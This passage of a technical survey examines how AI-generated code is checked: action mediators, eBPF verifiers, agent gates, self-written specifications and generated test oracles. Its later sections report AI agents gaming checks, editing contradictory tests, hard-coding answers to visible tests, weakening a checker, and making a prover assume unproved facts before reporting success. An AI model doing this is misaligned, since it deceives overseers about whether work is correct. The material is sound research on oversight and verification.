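Other protections would miss this error. An IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach, would allow the write because the data comes from the right buffer and the IOMMU never receives block numbers. A monitor that checks only whether commands are safe for the disk would also allow it, since block 200 exists. Tests sample only some block numbers, so if a driver misdirected writes to one block in a million, a test of 1,000 random blocks would miss the error 99.9 per cent of the time. The mediator catches the error the first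 time it occurs because it can compare the write with the original request.

### Six conditions for mediation

The comparison is easy because what a disk command does is clear from the command itself. Hu and colleagues give six conditions that determine whether a mediator can work elsewhere.

| Condition | What the mediator must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Legibility | Tell from a single action which operation it belongs to |
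| Observable inputs | Read everything that the rule for that operation depends on |
| Correlatability | Group actions into operations and put them in order |
| Completeness | Handle every outside effect, with no way round it |
| Enumerable outcomes | List in advance every result an action can return |
| Explicit durability | Check a separate command that makes data survive a crash |

Legibility, observable inputs and correlatability depend on the kind of action the mediator receives. Suppose the generated component is a file system, which organises a disk into files and directories, and the mediator receives only its writes to disk blocks. When one write changes the block that lists a directory's contents and another changes the map of used space, the mediator can't tell whether they create, remove or rename a directory, or corrupt the disk. It also can't tell whether the user is allowed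 to create a directory, because a block write doesn't include the user's permissions. And when several operations run at once, their writes arrive mixed together, with no labels to show which operation each belongs to.

The mediator could recover this information only by reimplementing much of the file system, which would make it about as complicated as the code it checks. Placing the mediator one level higher, where requests still have the form "create this directory for this user", avoids this problem. However, it then has to keep its own record of the directory tree and a fingerprint of each file.

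The remaining conditions are engineering problems. Completeness fails if, for example, the driver shares writable memory with the kernel and can change it without proposing anything. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) states a related requirement for agents, Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a), which means that the monitor must have approved every effect that action a has in state S. A tool modified since its approval may do more than its name suggests. Making data durable takes a separate command because a disk may report success before the data would survive a power cut.

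### Checking before the run or at each action

Hu and colleagues classify earlier designs by when a check happens and what it checks. A permission check determines whether an action is allowed, and a correctness check determines whether it is the action the specification calls for.

| | Permission | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program runs | Lists of allowed operations, the eBPF verifier | Proofs, tests derived from the specification |
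| At each action | Sandboxes, device-safety monitors | The mediator |

The eBPF verifier is the most widely used example of checking permission before code runs. eBPF lets people load small programs into the Linux kernel, much like the packet filters that Necula and Lee studied. The verifier follows every path through a program, tracks the range of values each register could hold, and rejects the program if any path might access forbidden memory or fail to end.

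This makes the verifier reject some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes one that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes n bytes, and the second starts at position n and takes at most 800 − n bytes. The second write can never pass byte 800, because n + (800 − n) = 800. But the verifier tracks the starting position and the length separately, each as a value between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600.

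In two recent projects, such a program comes with a proof that a checker inside the kernel examines, as in proof-carrying code. While formalising that checker, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs, including proof steps that it accepted without checking. An unsafe program could get into the kernel with a forged proof. Their verified replacement rejects the forgeries and runs 1.3 times as fast, but it still depends on the eBPF verifier to produce the right condition to prove.

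Acceptance is also weak evidence that a program does its job. In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) examined 115 real eBPF programs and found nine bugs that the verifier had let through. One program copied 4,096 bytes starting from each file name, although most names are much shorter, and so exposed nearly 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory. Another returned the code 2, which means "pass" at one point in the network system but "drop" at the point where the program ran, so it dropped packets it should have passed. The verifier was not at fault, because these errors break no rule that it enforces.

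A check made before a program runs also relies on what happens afterwards. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected known vulnerabilities from kernel fixes, automated bug reports and public records. The largest share arose at run time, when accepted programs interact with live kernel objects, and smaller shares arose in the verifier and the compiler. Checking each action might not have prevented these vulnerabilities, because a mediator also relies on the code that carries out its commands.

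Checking in advance has the clear advantage that it can refuse a program before the program has done anything, whereas a mediator that refuses the fifth of ten actions leaves the first four in place. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lock doesn't make a series of actions all-or-nothing. The mediator can offer an all-or-nothing operation only as a single action.

### Fixed gates for generated scripts and agents

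Several systems apply fixed checks to code or actions that a language model produces. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) uses a transpiler, a program that translates code into other code. It first breaks a generated Python script into its grammatical parts and rejects any part that is not on a list of allowed ones. It then runs the script one statement at a time, with limits on time and on which tools the script may call. In one example, a script searches Wikipedia, adds to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP stops it at that last line, after the permitted calls have already run.

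STELP blocked all 470 unsafe samples in a test set and allowed 98.1 per cent of the 164 safe ones, with a typical delay of a fraction of a millisecond. Users should expect worse results, because Shinde and colleagues wrote the list by hand to contain only what those same safe samples needed. Scripts with other legitimate needs would require a longer list, which might let more unsafe code through.

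*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing rules about agents, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can run before any bank transfer, check whether the recipient is a family member, and ask the user if not. With handwritten rules, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in a test set, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Rules like these can check some aspects of correctness, but only those their writers put into the conditions.

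The gate may also have bugs. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, therefore prove properties of the gate instead of the agent. Their proof covers any action of the permitted types that the AI might return, so it holds however capable or hostile the AI is. They applied it to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, and proved that file reads stay inside one folder, that tool calls stay on a list, and that the number of steps stays within a limit.

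The choice of action types matters as much as the proof. If one type is "run this shell command", the gate can approve the command without controlling what it does. The guarantee also assumes that the agent has no other route to the outside world, which is Hu and colleagues' completeness condition.

### What the design costs and leaves open

Hu and colleagues wrote a position paper with no implementation, formal proof or measurements. They say it is fair to doubt whether real drivers would meet their standard, which requires the mediator to be much simpler than the code it checks.

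The nearest evidence comes from *Device Driver Safety Through a Reference Validation Mechanism* (Williams, Reynolds and colleagues, 2008), in which untrusted drivers ran behind a monitor that checked each interaction with the device against a specification. A network card kept roughly its normal throughput, though sending small packets was slower. In a video-streaming test, the monitored drivers used about 2.5 times as much processor time as drivers inside the kernel. Writing a specification took an estimated one to five days per device, but the same specification could work for any driver for that device, which would suit drivers that a model keeps rewriting.

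Williams and colleagues also made a driver misbehave by randomly altering about one operation in 16,384. The 31st run ruined the network card when no specification was enforced, but they completed 1,200 runs with the specification enforced. They did not try to check that a driver does what an application asked, so their monitor would have allowed the write to block 200. Their figures therefore show that checking permission at each action adds acceptable overhead, but not how much overhead checking correctness would add.

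Even a perfect mediator would guarantee only that committed actions follow a sequence the specification allows. It wouldn't guarantee progress. A hostile driver may propose nothing or always pick the worst permitted option, so the system needs deadlines and a fallback. The mediator also wouldn't prevent timing leaks, since a driver could encode a secret in how long it waits before each legitimate command. If the specification is wrong, the mediator will enforce the wrong rules.

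### The customer records behind a mediator

In the customer-records case, only the mediator, not the agent, would have a password that allows deletions. The company would write the mediator's rule beforehand, and it would allow a deletion only if the customer last logged in more than 90 days ago and has no standing order. The mediator would look up both facts itself.

The agent's program still misreads "inactive" and proposes to delete customers B and C. The mediator deletes B but refuses to delete C because C has a monthly standing order. The agent's own checker accepted both deletions, but that doesn't affect the mediator's decision. If a customer sets up a standing order after the program reads the data but before the deletion, the token is out of date and the mediator refuses that deletion too.

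A gate that checked only permission would not have helped. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's file and network operations against a policy the user writes, but the system's guarantees do not cover misuse of authorised services. If an agent had authority to delete customer records, deleting C would be that kind of misuse.

The six conditions still apply. The mediator can't apply the rule if standing orders are in a payments system it can't read. If deleting a customer also deletes that customer's invoices, the action does more than the mediator approved. And if the program never proposes B, the record stays, because the mediator can't make the program finish its work.

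In the disk driver example, the kernel's request specifies the block, but here the company's instruction doesn't specify the customers. The mediator therefore needs a rule that contains most of the task, which leaves the generated program little to do except find candidates. Mediation is most useful when checking an action is much simpler than working out which action to take.

Now suppose the agent writes the mediator's rule in the same session as the deletion program, and the rule counts only logins. The mediator is still the only component with the password and still checks every token, but it deletes customer C. Its miss rate for this misreading is 100 per cent, the same as the agent's original checker. The mediator would still catch some ordinary bugs, such as a program that tried to delete customer A. A hostile generator could remove even that protection by writing a rule that permits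 everything. VeriGuard's policies are also written by a model, so they are exposed to the same problem.

Wang and colleagues tested rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote from short safety requirements. These rules caught 87 per cent of risky code, compared with over 90 per cent for handwritten rules. In driving, they prevented five of eight traffic violations, while the handwritten rules prevented all eight. Some generated rules protected only the files named in the examples. Another, meant to stop harmful spills, banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. Current models would probably do better than o1, which is an old model. However, o1 had the advantage that people had stated each requirement separately, which the agent in the customer-records case lacks.

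To test how seeing the code affects the rules, Moon and Varshney had models write formal rules for two agent programs, once with access to the code and once without. For one program, the supplied template had no field for the program's important effects. The model without access used another field as a stand-in and wrote a substantive rule. The model with access left the field empty, so its rule applied to an empty list and was true whatever the agent did. The proof succeeded, and the rule passed all three checks meant to detect weak specifications.

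That is one program, so it shows only that this can happen. Moon and Varshney also propose checking that every rule has something to apply to. This check would catch the empty rule, but not the rule in the customer-records case, which applies to every deletion and uses the wrong definition of activity.

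## Who writes the specification that code is checked against

A proof kernel and a mediator both compare generated code with a specification that they take as given. If the agent in the customer-records case had written that specification, neither would have saved Customer C's record. Even a perfectly sound verifier accepts a wrong program that meets a wrong specification, because soundness relates a program to its specification.

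### The misreading as a formula

Let D be the set of customers that the program proposes to delete, login(c) the number of days since customer c last logged in, and order(c) the statement that c has a standing order. The company's requirement R and the agent's specification Ŝ are:

R: for every c in D, login(c) > 90 and not order(c)

Ŝ: for every c in D, login(c) > 90

The agent's program puts a customer in D exactly when login(c) > 90, so it satisfies Ŝ for every possible database. A prover could confirm this almost immediately. Customer C last logged in 200 days ago but has a standing order, so deleting C satisfies Ŝ and violates R.

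In Sion and April's terms, P ⊨ S holds but S ∧ W ⊨ R fails. Both might hold at another company where every customer with a standing order also logged in at least once every 90 days. That fact would belong to W, the assumptions about the environment, and Ŝ would be good enough. Both companies could run the same code with the same proof, and only someone who knew the customers could tell which company had a problem.

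The formula for R also omits the requirement that every customer who meets both conditions is in D. A program that deletes nobody therefore satisfies the formula, because D is then empty, even though the company asked for deletions. Even a one-line specification can easily omit something, and a verifier can't report the omission.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. The specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 passes verification, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

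### Programs that verify against their own specifications

Qian, Dong and colleagues built VeriCodeBench to measure how often models' own specifications fall short (*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, 2026). It has 400 programming problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. A model receives a short requirement in ordinary language and a function's signature (its name, inputs and output type). The model writes a formal specification and then code to satisfy it, and an existing verifier for the language checks the code against the specification. The model can't change the specification once it has started on the code.

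Averaged over four models, 71.0 per cent of the programs passed verification, but only 44.1 per cent both passed and had a specification that covered the full requirement. About 38 per cent of the verified programs had therefore been checked against an incomplete specification. The gap was widest in C, where 56 per cent passed and 17 per cent met both conditions. In Python the figures were about 75 and 63 per cent.

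To judge whether the specifications were complete, Qian and colleagues wrote a fixed list of obligations for each problem by hand and used an SMT solver to compare the model's clauses with it. Another model acting as judge might have shared the errors of the model that wrote the specifications. For an obligation g about the result, the solver looks for a set of generated clauses U such that U ⊨ g. It checks whether U can be true while g is false, and if that is impossible, the specification covers g.

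In one problem, a Python function should return x when a flag is true and y when it is false. A model's specification contained only the clause "if the flag is true, the result is x", so a faulty function that always returns x would have passed verification. The specification scored one out of two because it covered only half of the requirement.

The test for preconditions runs in the opposite direction, g ⊨ U. Suppose the requirement allows any whole number, but the model's precondition allows only positive ones. This makes the proof easier, because the code no longer has to handle zero or negative numbers. "Any whole number" doesn't imply "positive", so the model gets no credit for this precondition.

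The scoring is mechanical and can be too generous or too harsh. One suitable set of clauses is enough for credit, so the score can miss an extra clause that wrongly excludes some inputs. Clauses that the tool can't interpret earn nothing. Where a short requirement left a detail implicit, the researchers' reference specification settled it, so some of the "missing" obligations may be details that the model had no way to know. The gap between 71.0 and 44.1 per cent is therefore an imprecise measure of misreading. But instructions in ordinary work also leave out details, and a verifier gives no warning when the model fills them in wrongly.

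The pass rate can fail to reveal the problem at all. In Rust, Kimi K2.7 Code produced 91 verified programs from its own specifications and 91 from complete specifications that the researchers supplied. Of the 91 programs verified against its own specifications, only 57 had complete specifications.

Repairing the code doesn't help much either. With DeepSeek V3.2 in C, repair raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number whose specifications also covered the requirement rose only from 8 to 11. Asking the models to list the constraints in the requirement and review their own specifications raised average coverage from 72 to 78 per cent. The fuller specifications were often harder to satisfy, and even with repair, only 49.1 per cent of the programs were verified and had specifications that covered the requirement.

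A program can pass verification even when almost nothing is specified. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a set of short coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those had no postcondition. For these programs, the proof covered properties such as whether the program ends, but not whether its answer is right. The omission follows from the method's example prompt, which has no postcondition either. In a separate pipeline, they required every program to have a postcondition tied to a written specification, and 11 to 15 per cent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

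### Two faults in proved security software

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes two faults that formal proof missed in a collection of security software. Coding agents wrote nearly all of the software in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal proof. The prover confirmed all 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements it must prove about the code.

One fault was in SSH, the protocol for secure remote login, which derives its encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order. The published standard and the agent's code had different orders, where ‖ means joining items end to end:

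Standard: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

Agent: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

The obligations for this module ruled out run-time errors such as overflow, but none concerned the order of the fields. Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. The opening exchange appeared to work because it depends only on H, but the first encrypted packet did not decrypt correctly.

The other fault was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that is designed to resist quantum computers and comes in several sizes. The encoding routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code met every proof obligation and passed the official known-answer tests (inputs with published correct outputs) for the smallest size, but the tests for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

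Both outside checks relied on readings of the standard that the agent had not produced. A second copy of the agent's SSH program would have been useless as a test partner, because both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and exchanged packets successfully. Human review protects less against this sort of omission. Philipp says the human's main duty is to check the specification against the standard, but a reviewer who reads only the statements in the specification can easily overlook a missing one.

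A company's rule about inactive customers has no published test results or second implementation. The remaining possibility is that a reviewer spots the error by reading the code.

### Reviewers without a specification

Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments on this, each with five short Python functions that contained one planted bug. A model reviewed each function five times without a specification. For comparison, Zietsman ran test scenarios that stated the correct behaviour, and these caught every bug.

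The bugs in the first experiment were textbook errors, such as a wrong boundary when dividing a list into pages. Claude found all five in every run. The second experiment used bugs that violated the conventions of particular trades. At first, comments in the code stated those conventions, which gave the reviewer a specification. With neutral comments, Claude still found three of the bugs every time and a fourth in four out of five runs. It never found the fifth, an interest-rate calculation that used the wrong kind of interpolation for bond markets.

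The third experiment used four reviewing models and rules from five trades.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
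| Electricity billing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The diagnosis rule comes from ICD-10-CM, a coding system for medical records. Its codes V00 to Y99 describe external causes, such as how an injury happened, and may not appear as the principal diagnosis. All four models missed the violation of this rule in all 20 runs. In the fuel function, someone had swapped the 30-minute reserve for jets with the 45-minute reserve for piston aircraft. Claude asserted in every run that the swapped values were the official ones.

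The experiments are too small to yield reliable rates, and Zietsman acknowledges their other limits. The bugs were planted and the test scenarios targeted exactly those bugs, so the scenarios' perfect score doesn't show how well ordinary specifications would perform. Two of the four reviewers in the last experiment use Anthropic models. Small clues also affected the scores. When Zietsman removed an unused import from the gas-trading function, Amazon Q's score fell from five out of five to two.

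Newer models probably know more published rules, perhaps including the one about diagnosis codes. Zietsman points out that the hardest case is an unpublished internal policy, which a public experiment can't test. The company's rule about standing orders is such a policy. A reviewer who had only the deletion program would find correct date arithmetic and no sign that anything was missing.

### Whether generated oracles follow the code or the requirement

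A model that writes an oracle can take the expected result from the requirement, from the code, or from general knowledge. If the model can see the code, the oracle tends to follow it. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested four models, now old, on 24 Java projects and found that their oracles mainly captured what a program did, not what its developers intended. Meaningful names in the tests improved the results, presumably because they indicate some of what the developers intended. The paper concluded that people need to inspect every oracle a model suggests.

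In the more recent experiment described above, tests written from the description alone detected more faults than tests written after the faulty code. This held even when Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the descriptions on one set of tasks with vaguer or less complete versions. Tests written from these versions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests written with the original description and the code together.

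The weakness of generated tests seems to be mostly in their expected results rather than their choice of inputs. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied 6,066 faulty programs written by models. Generated test suites triggered the wrong behaviour in roughly a third of them, but detected the fault in only 1 or 2 per cent. The researchers then hid the code and had the models rewrite the expected results from the task description. In the best case, detection rose from 1 to 28.6 per cent, but in most cases the gain was much smaller.

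A wrong oracle that enters a project's test suite becomes a specification for later programmers. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, injected faults into 145 past changes to three Python libraries, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8 to 17 per cent of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. These false oracles would reject a later repair. Only 2 to 5 per cent detected the fault.

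The design of the experiment partly explains this imbalance. The model had no separate requirement to work from, and it revised each test until the test passed on the faulty code or the attempts ran out. However, existing tools also work this way, and between 83 and 91 per cent of the false oracles still enforced their fault at the end of the project history that the researchers followed.

Formal specifications can follow faulty code too. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a requirement and a C program, and asked for a specification to check the program against the requirement. The benchmark included 903 incorrect programs written by human programmers, and the models weren't told which programs were incorrect. A faithful specification should make verification fail on an incorrect program, but each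 model's specifications did so for only about a quarter of the 903.

Wrong programs passed verification in 185 of 2,709 attempts (6.8 per cent), and correct programs passed in 277 of 1,500 (18.5 per cent). In 111 of the 185 cases, the specification described the program's wrong behaviour, and in the other 74 it was too weak to exclude that behaviour. A pass was about 2.7 times as likely for a correct program as for a wrong one, or about seven times as likely with GPT-5.5, the best of the three models. A pass is therefore useful evidence that a program is correct, but far weaker evidence than most readers would expect from the term "formally verified". The models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so they might do better in normal use.

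Specifications that copy the code are also easier to prove. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a correct program counts the cells in a diamond pattern with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition with the same formula, and the verifier accepted it. When GPT-5.5 also had the requirement, it defined the pattern step by step, as the requirement did, and the verifier couldn't prove that this definition matched the formula. A process that keeps only the specifications that verify will therefore tend to keep copies of the code, even when the code is wrong.

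One experiment seems to give the opposite result. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) asked five models to write oracles for ten real bugs in a Java library. The models received a plain-language requirement and the function's signature, but no code. Four of the five wrote oracles that agreed more often with the requirement than with the program's actual behaviour. Oracles from DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate model, matched a reference based on the requirement in 88.9 per cent of cases and the program's behaviour in 85.9 per cent.

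The differences are small, partly because the reference and the program agreed in 95.8 per cent of cases. Ma and Eisty also wrote each requirement by working backwards from the bug fix, which gave the models more help than an ordinary instruction would. They describe the work as a pilot. The result is consistent with the others because these models had no code to follow. It supports writing the oracle from the requirement before any code exists, provided the requirement contains the relevant detail.

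### Invented requirements

If that detail is missing, a tester without the code has to guess, and some guesses become requirements that nobody set. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, gave a testing model a short request for a function, either alone or with a list of rules that the function had to follow. The model wrote the same number of tests either way. When it had no rules, its instructions were to try invalid inputs and unusual cases.

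After repair, the code was correct 38 percentage points more often when the tester had the rules. The tester without the rules also rejected 33 per cent of the already correct programs, while the tester with them rejected none. An invented requirement can cause a false alarm, and the repair step may then change the code to meet it. In one example, a function should display an hour as "1h", but a test expected "1h 0m 0s", so repair would push the code towards the wrong output.

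Haeri and Ghelichi also tested the effect of the rules' content separately from the effect of their format. The tester caught 27 of 30 bugs when the rules were written as an ordinary paragraph and all 30 when they were written as a numbered list. A tester that planned its tests without the rules caught only two. Another method, which generated many random inputs and checked general properties, caught 28 but also invented requirements.

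The researchers chose requests that left out important cases, so the benefit would be smaller where the request is already complete. On algorithmic problems with full descriptions, the rules made no difference. The rules in these experiments were also correct. A tester given an incorrect rule, such as "inactive means no login for 90 days", would have enforced it just as consistently.

Some invented requirements are sensible. A tester of the deletion program might insist that the company email customers before it deletes their records. The company may want this or may have decided against it. Neither the code nor the instruction shows which, so only someone with authority over the records can settle the question.

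### What the requirement's owner can check

Supporters of generated specifications can reply that a model may draft them as long as the person responsible approves them. That person has much less to read than if they reviewed the code when the specification is much shorter, as with the 26-line frozen specification of the LRAT checker described earlier.

But the person who knows the requirement may not be able to read even 26 lines. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) advises users to state the intended behaviour formally. In its tests, 39.9 per cent of generated functions verified when the models were given the fullest formal description, and 24.6 per cent when they were given only ordinary language. A programmer can follow this advice, but the person who knows about standing orders may work in accounts and never have seen a postcondition.

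Concrete cases are easier to judge. Almost anyone in that department could answer "This customer last logged in 200 days ago and pays by standing order every month. Should we delete the record?" But an agent that has overlooked standing orders will not ask this. An open question such as "What counts as activity?" is better than a request to approve "no login for 90 days", which a busy person may accept because it sounds reasonable.

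The owner could also inspect a random sample of the proposed deletions. Suppose that 2 per cent of the customers on the list have standing orders. A sample of 50 would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 would have a 95 per cent chance. At ten seconds per record, checking 150 records would take 25 minutes. The owner would also need to see each customer's payments, because they could not spot the error from names and login dates alone.

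The company can do much of this work before the task. It could define an active customer once, test the definition on awkward cases, and use it for every later program that deletes or contacts customers. Philipp spent about 16 hours supervising agents on three components, including the SSH program and FrodoKEM. That much time is reasonable for software that will stay in use, but not for a script that an agent writes and runs within a few minutes.

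During a live task, a person can realistically answer a short question or judge a few examples. While waiting for the answer, the agent can take any action that every reading of the instruction permits. It can delete Customer B, who has neither logged in recently nor set up a standing order, but it should leave Customer C until someone replies. A delayed deletion usually does little harm, but a delayed payment or security fix may do much more, so the company should decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers. If the agent continued with the most plausible interpretation, as VeriGuard does in its autonomous mode, it would probably read "inactive" as "has not logged in" and delete Customer C's record.

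## What happens when passing the check is the generator's goal

In the customer-records case, the agent overlooked standing orders by accident, and its checker repeated the mistake. Suppose instead that the agent understands the company's rule and writes a checker that rejects any deletion of a customer with a standing order. Its deletion program can't read the payments system, so the program keeps failing the check. The agent could find a way to get the payments data, or stop and report the problem. It could also remove the standing-order condition from the checker, which takes the least work and would let the deletion program pass. Customer C's record would be lost again, even though the agent understood the rule from the start.

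The escape-rate formula takes the generator's faults as given before the check runs. But a generator that keeps working until it passes the check will repair or discard the faults the verifier catches and keep the ones the verifier misses.

### Selection by repeated attempts

In an invented example, a generator works on 1,000 tasks and submits programs for each until one passes. The verifier accepts every correct program and catches every fault except one kind, its blind spot. On the 800 easy tasks, 90 per cent of attempts are correct and the verifier catches the rest. On the 200 hard tasks, 5 per cent of attempts are correct, 15 per cent have the blind-spot fault, and 80 per cent have a fault that the verifier catches.

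| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with an accepted program | Faulty programs among them | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 30 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 897 | 73 | 8.2% |
| 10 | 979 | 134 | 13.7% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 150 | 15.0% |

The share of faulty programs almost quadruples, although neither the generator nor the verifier has got worse. Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, where three out of four programs that can pass are faulty.

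On any single task, the share stays the same however often the generator tries. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. The chance of ending up with a correct program after at most N independent attempts is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

For a hard task in the example, a is 0.05 and s is 0.20. More attempts bring the second factor close to 1, but a/s stays at 25 per cent, so the chance of a correct result never exceeds that. If the verifier had no blind spot, s would equal a, and enough attempts would produce a correct program for every task.

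How much the share rises also depends on how many programs the verifier rejects at first. In the earlier hypothetical example of 100,000 programs, retrying until everything passes raises the chance of a fault only from 4.1 to 4.5 per cent, because the verifier already accepts nine out of ten programs on hard tasks, leaving few to retry.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found the same effect in real programs. They let models that are now old make up to 200 attempts at short Python problems. They used a small test suite as the verifier and a much larger one to find which accepted programs were wrong. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for one Llama model and gradually for the Code Llama models. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best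 limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models shown, even if computing cost nothing.

Coding agents differ from this model because their attempts aren't independent. An agent receives the error message and edits the program in response. The edits may correct the program, or they may remove only what the check detects, in which case the faulty share can rise on a single task too. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a second set of tests that the agent never receives.

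### Visible and withheld tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built a benchmark around such a second set. Each of its 30 tasks asks an agent to write a whole system from a specification. The smallest is a parser of about 1,500 lines and the largest an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, and each of these covers one feature. The withheld tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a program c, the gap is

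Δ(c) = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on withheld tests

A database might pass every visible test for joining tables and for grouping rows, but fail a withheld query that does both. One such program passed all of its visible tests but only 35 per cent of the withheld ones.

The agents ran models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nearly all of them had close to perfect visible scores, so those scores hardly distinguished good systems from bad ones, but the withheld scores varied widely. The largest gap between visible and withheld scores was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search didn't reliably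 close the gap.

In one run, a search program prompted an agent for many versions of a C compiler and kept whichever scored best on the visible tests. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the withheld ones. A later version contained no compiler, only stored answers to the visible tests. The search selected it because it passed 97 per cent of the visible tests, although it passed none of the withheld ones.

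Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which usually means satisfying a measure without doing the task it stands for. That name is too broad for what they measured. By their own classification, deliberate exploits were rare, and far more programs had features that worked alone but not together. An honest programmer who found the combinations difficult would also produce a gap. Their test of a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision also suggests that a gap can arise without deliberate exploits. Its developers had used a public suite of more than 900 valid programs. The compiler failed about 17 per cent of the withheld tests, mostly because it accepted invalid programs, which nobody had tested it on.

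The gap is therefore a good measure of how far a visible pass overstates quality, but a poor measure of intent. Adding combined tests to the visible suite cut the gap on one database task from 35 to 9 points but raised it by 25 points on the C compiler.

In an earlier study of speeding up programs for graphics processors, the same researchers asked agents to review their own history for signs of exploitation. The review reduced exploitation at some settings and had no effect at others. On a second benchmark, reviewing after every improvement raised the exploitation rate from 44 to 65 per cent. It is not surprising that these reviews were unreliable, since the same agent produced both the work and the check.

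### Tests that no correct program can pass

A withheld test can't distinguish a program written to game the visible tests from one that is merely incomplete. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity in *ImpossibleBench* by changing existing tests to contradict the specification. Some tasks have one wrong expected result, and others have two tests that require different results for the same input. The authors instructed models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was wrong, so any pass violates the instructions.

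On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent. When the tests instead contained a single wrong expected result, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others left the tests alone but wrote code that recognised the test or interfered with the comparison of results. On short contest problems with a single wrong expected result, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

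More capable models generally violated the specification more often, whereas in *SpecBench* they had smaller gaps. These results are compatible because greater skill helps an agent finish a difficult task honestly, but on an impossible task it only makes a workaround easier to find. Anthropic's newer models violated the specification less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did, so training can change this tendency.

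Zhong and colleagues also tried several changes to the agents' working conditions:

- Several submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, and the violation rate on contradictory ones from 33 to 38 per cent.
- Hiding the tests reduced violations almost to zero, but it also reduced success on ordinary tasks.
- Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and stopped agents from editing them, but not from using other workarounds.
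- An option to stop and call for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

On the contest problems, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent. It cut o3's only to 33 per cent, so one model's result is not a reliable guide to another's.

A second model that read the transcripts caught 86 to 89 per cent of the violations on contest problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger tasks. In one case it accepted an agent's explanation that the wrong behaviour preserved compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had invented this excuse or misunderstood the task.

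### Agents that weaken the check itself

A wrong program is much harder to get past a formal prover than past a test suite, but an agent may be able to change what the prover has to prove. This happened in the project that produced the SSH program with the wrong key order. While writing an encryption scheme, the agent couldn't prove some of the obligations. According to Philipp, it made the prover assume the missing facts and then reported success.

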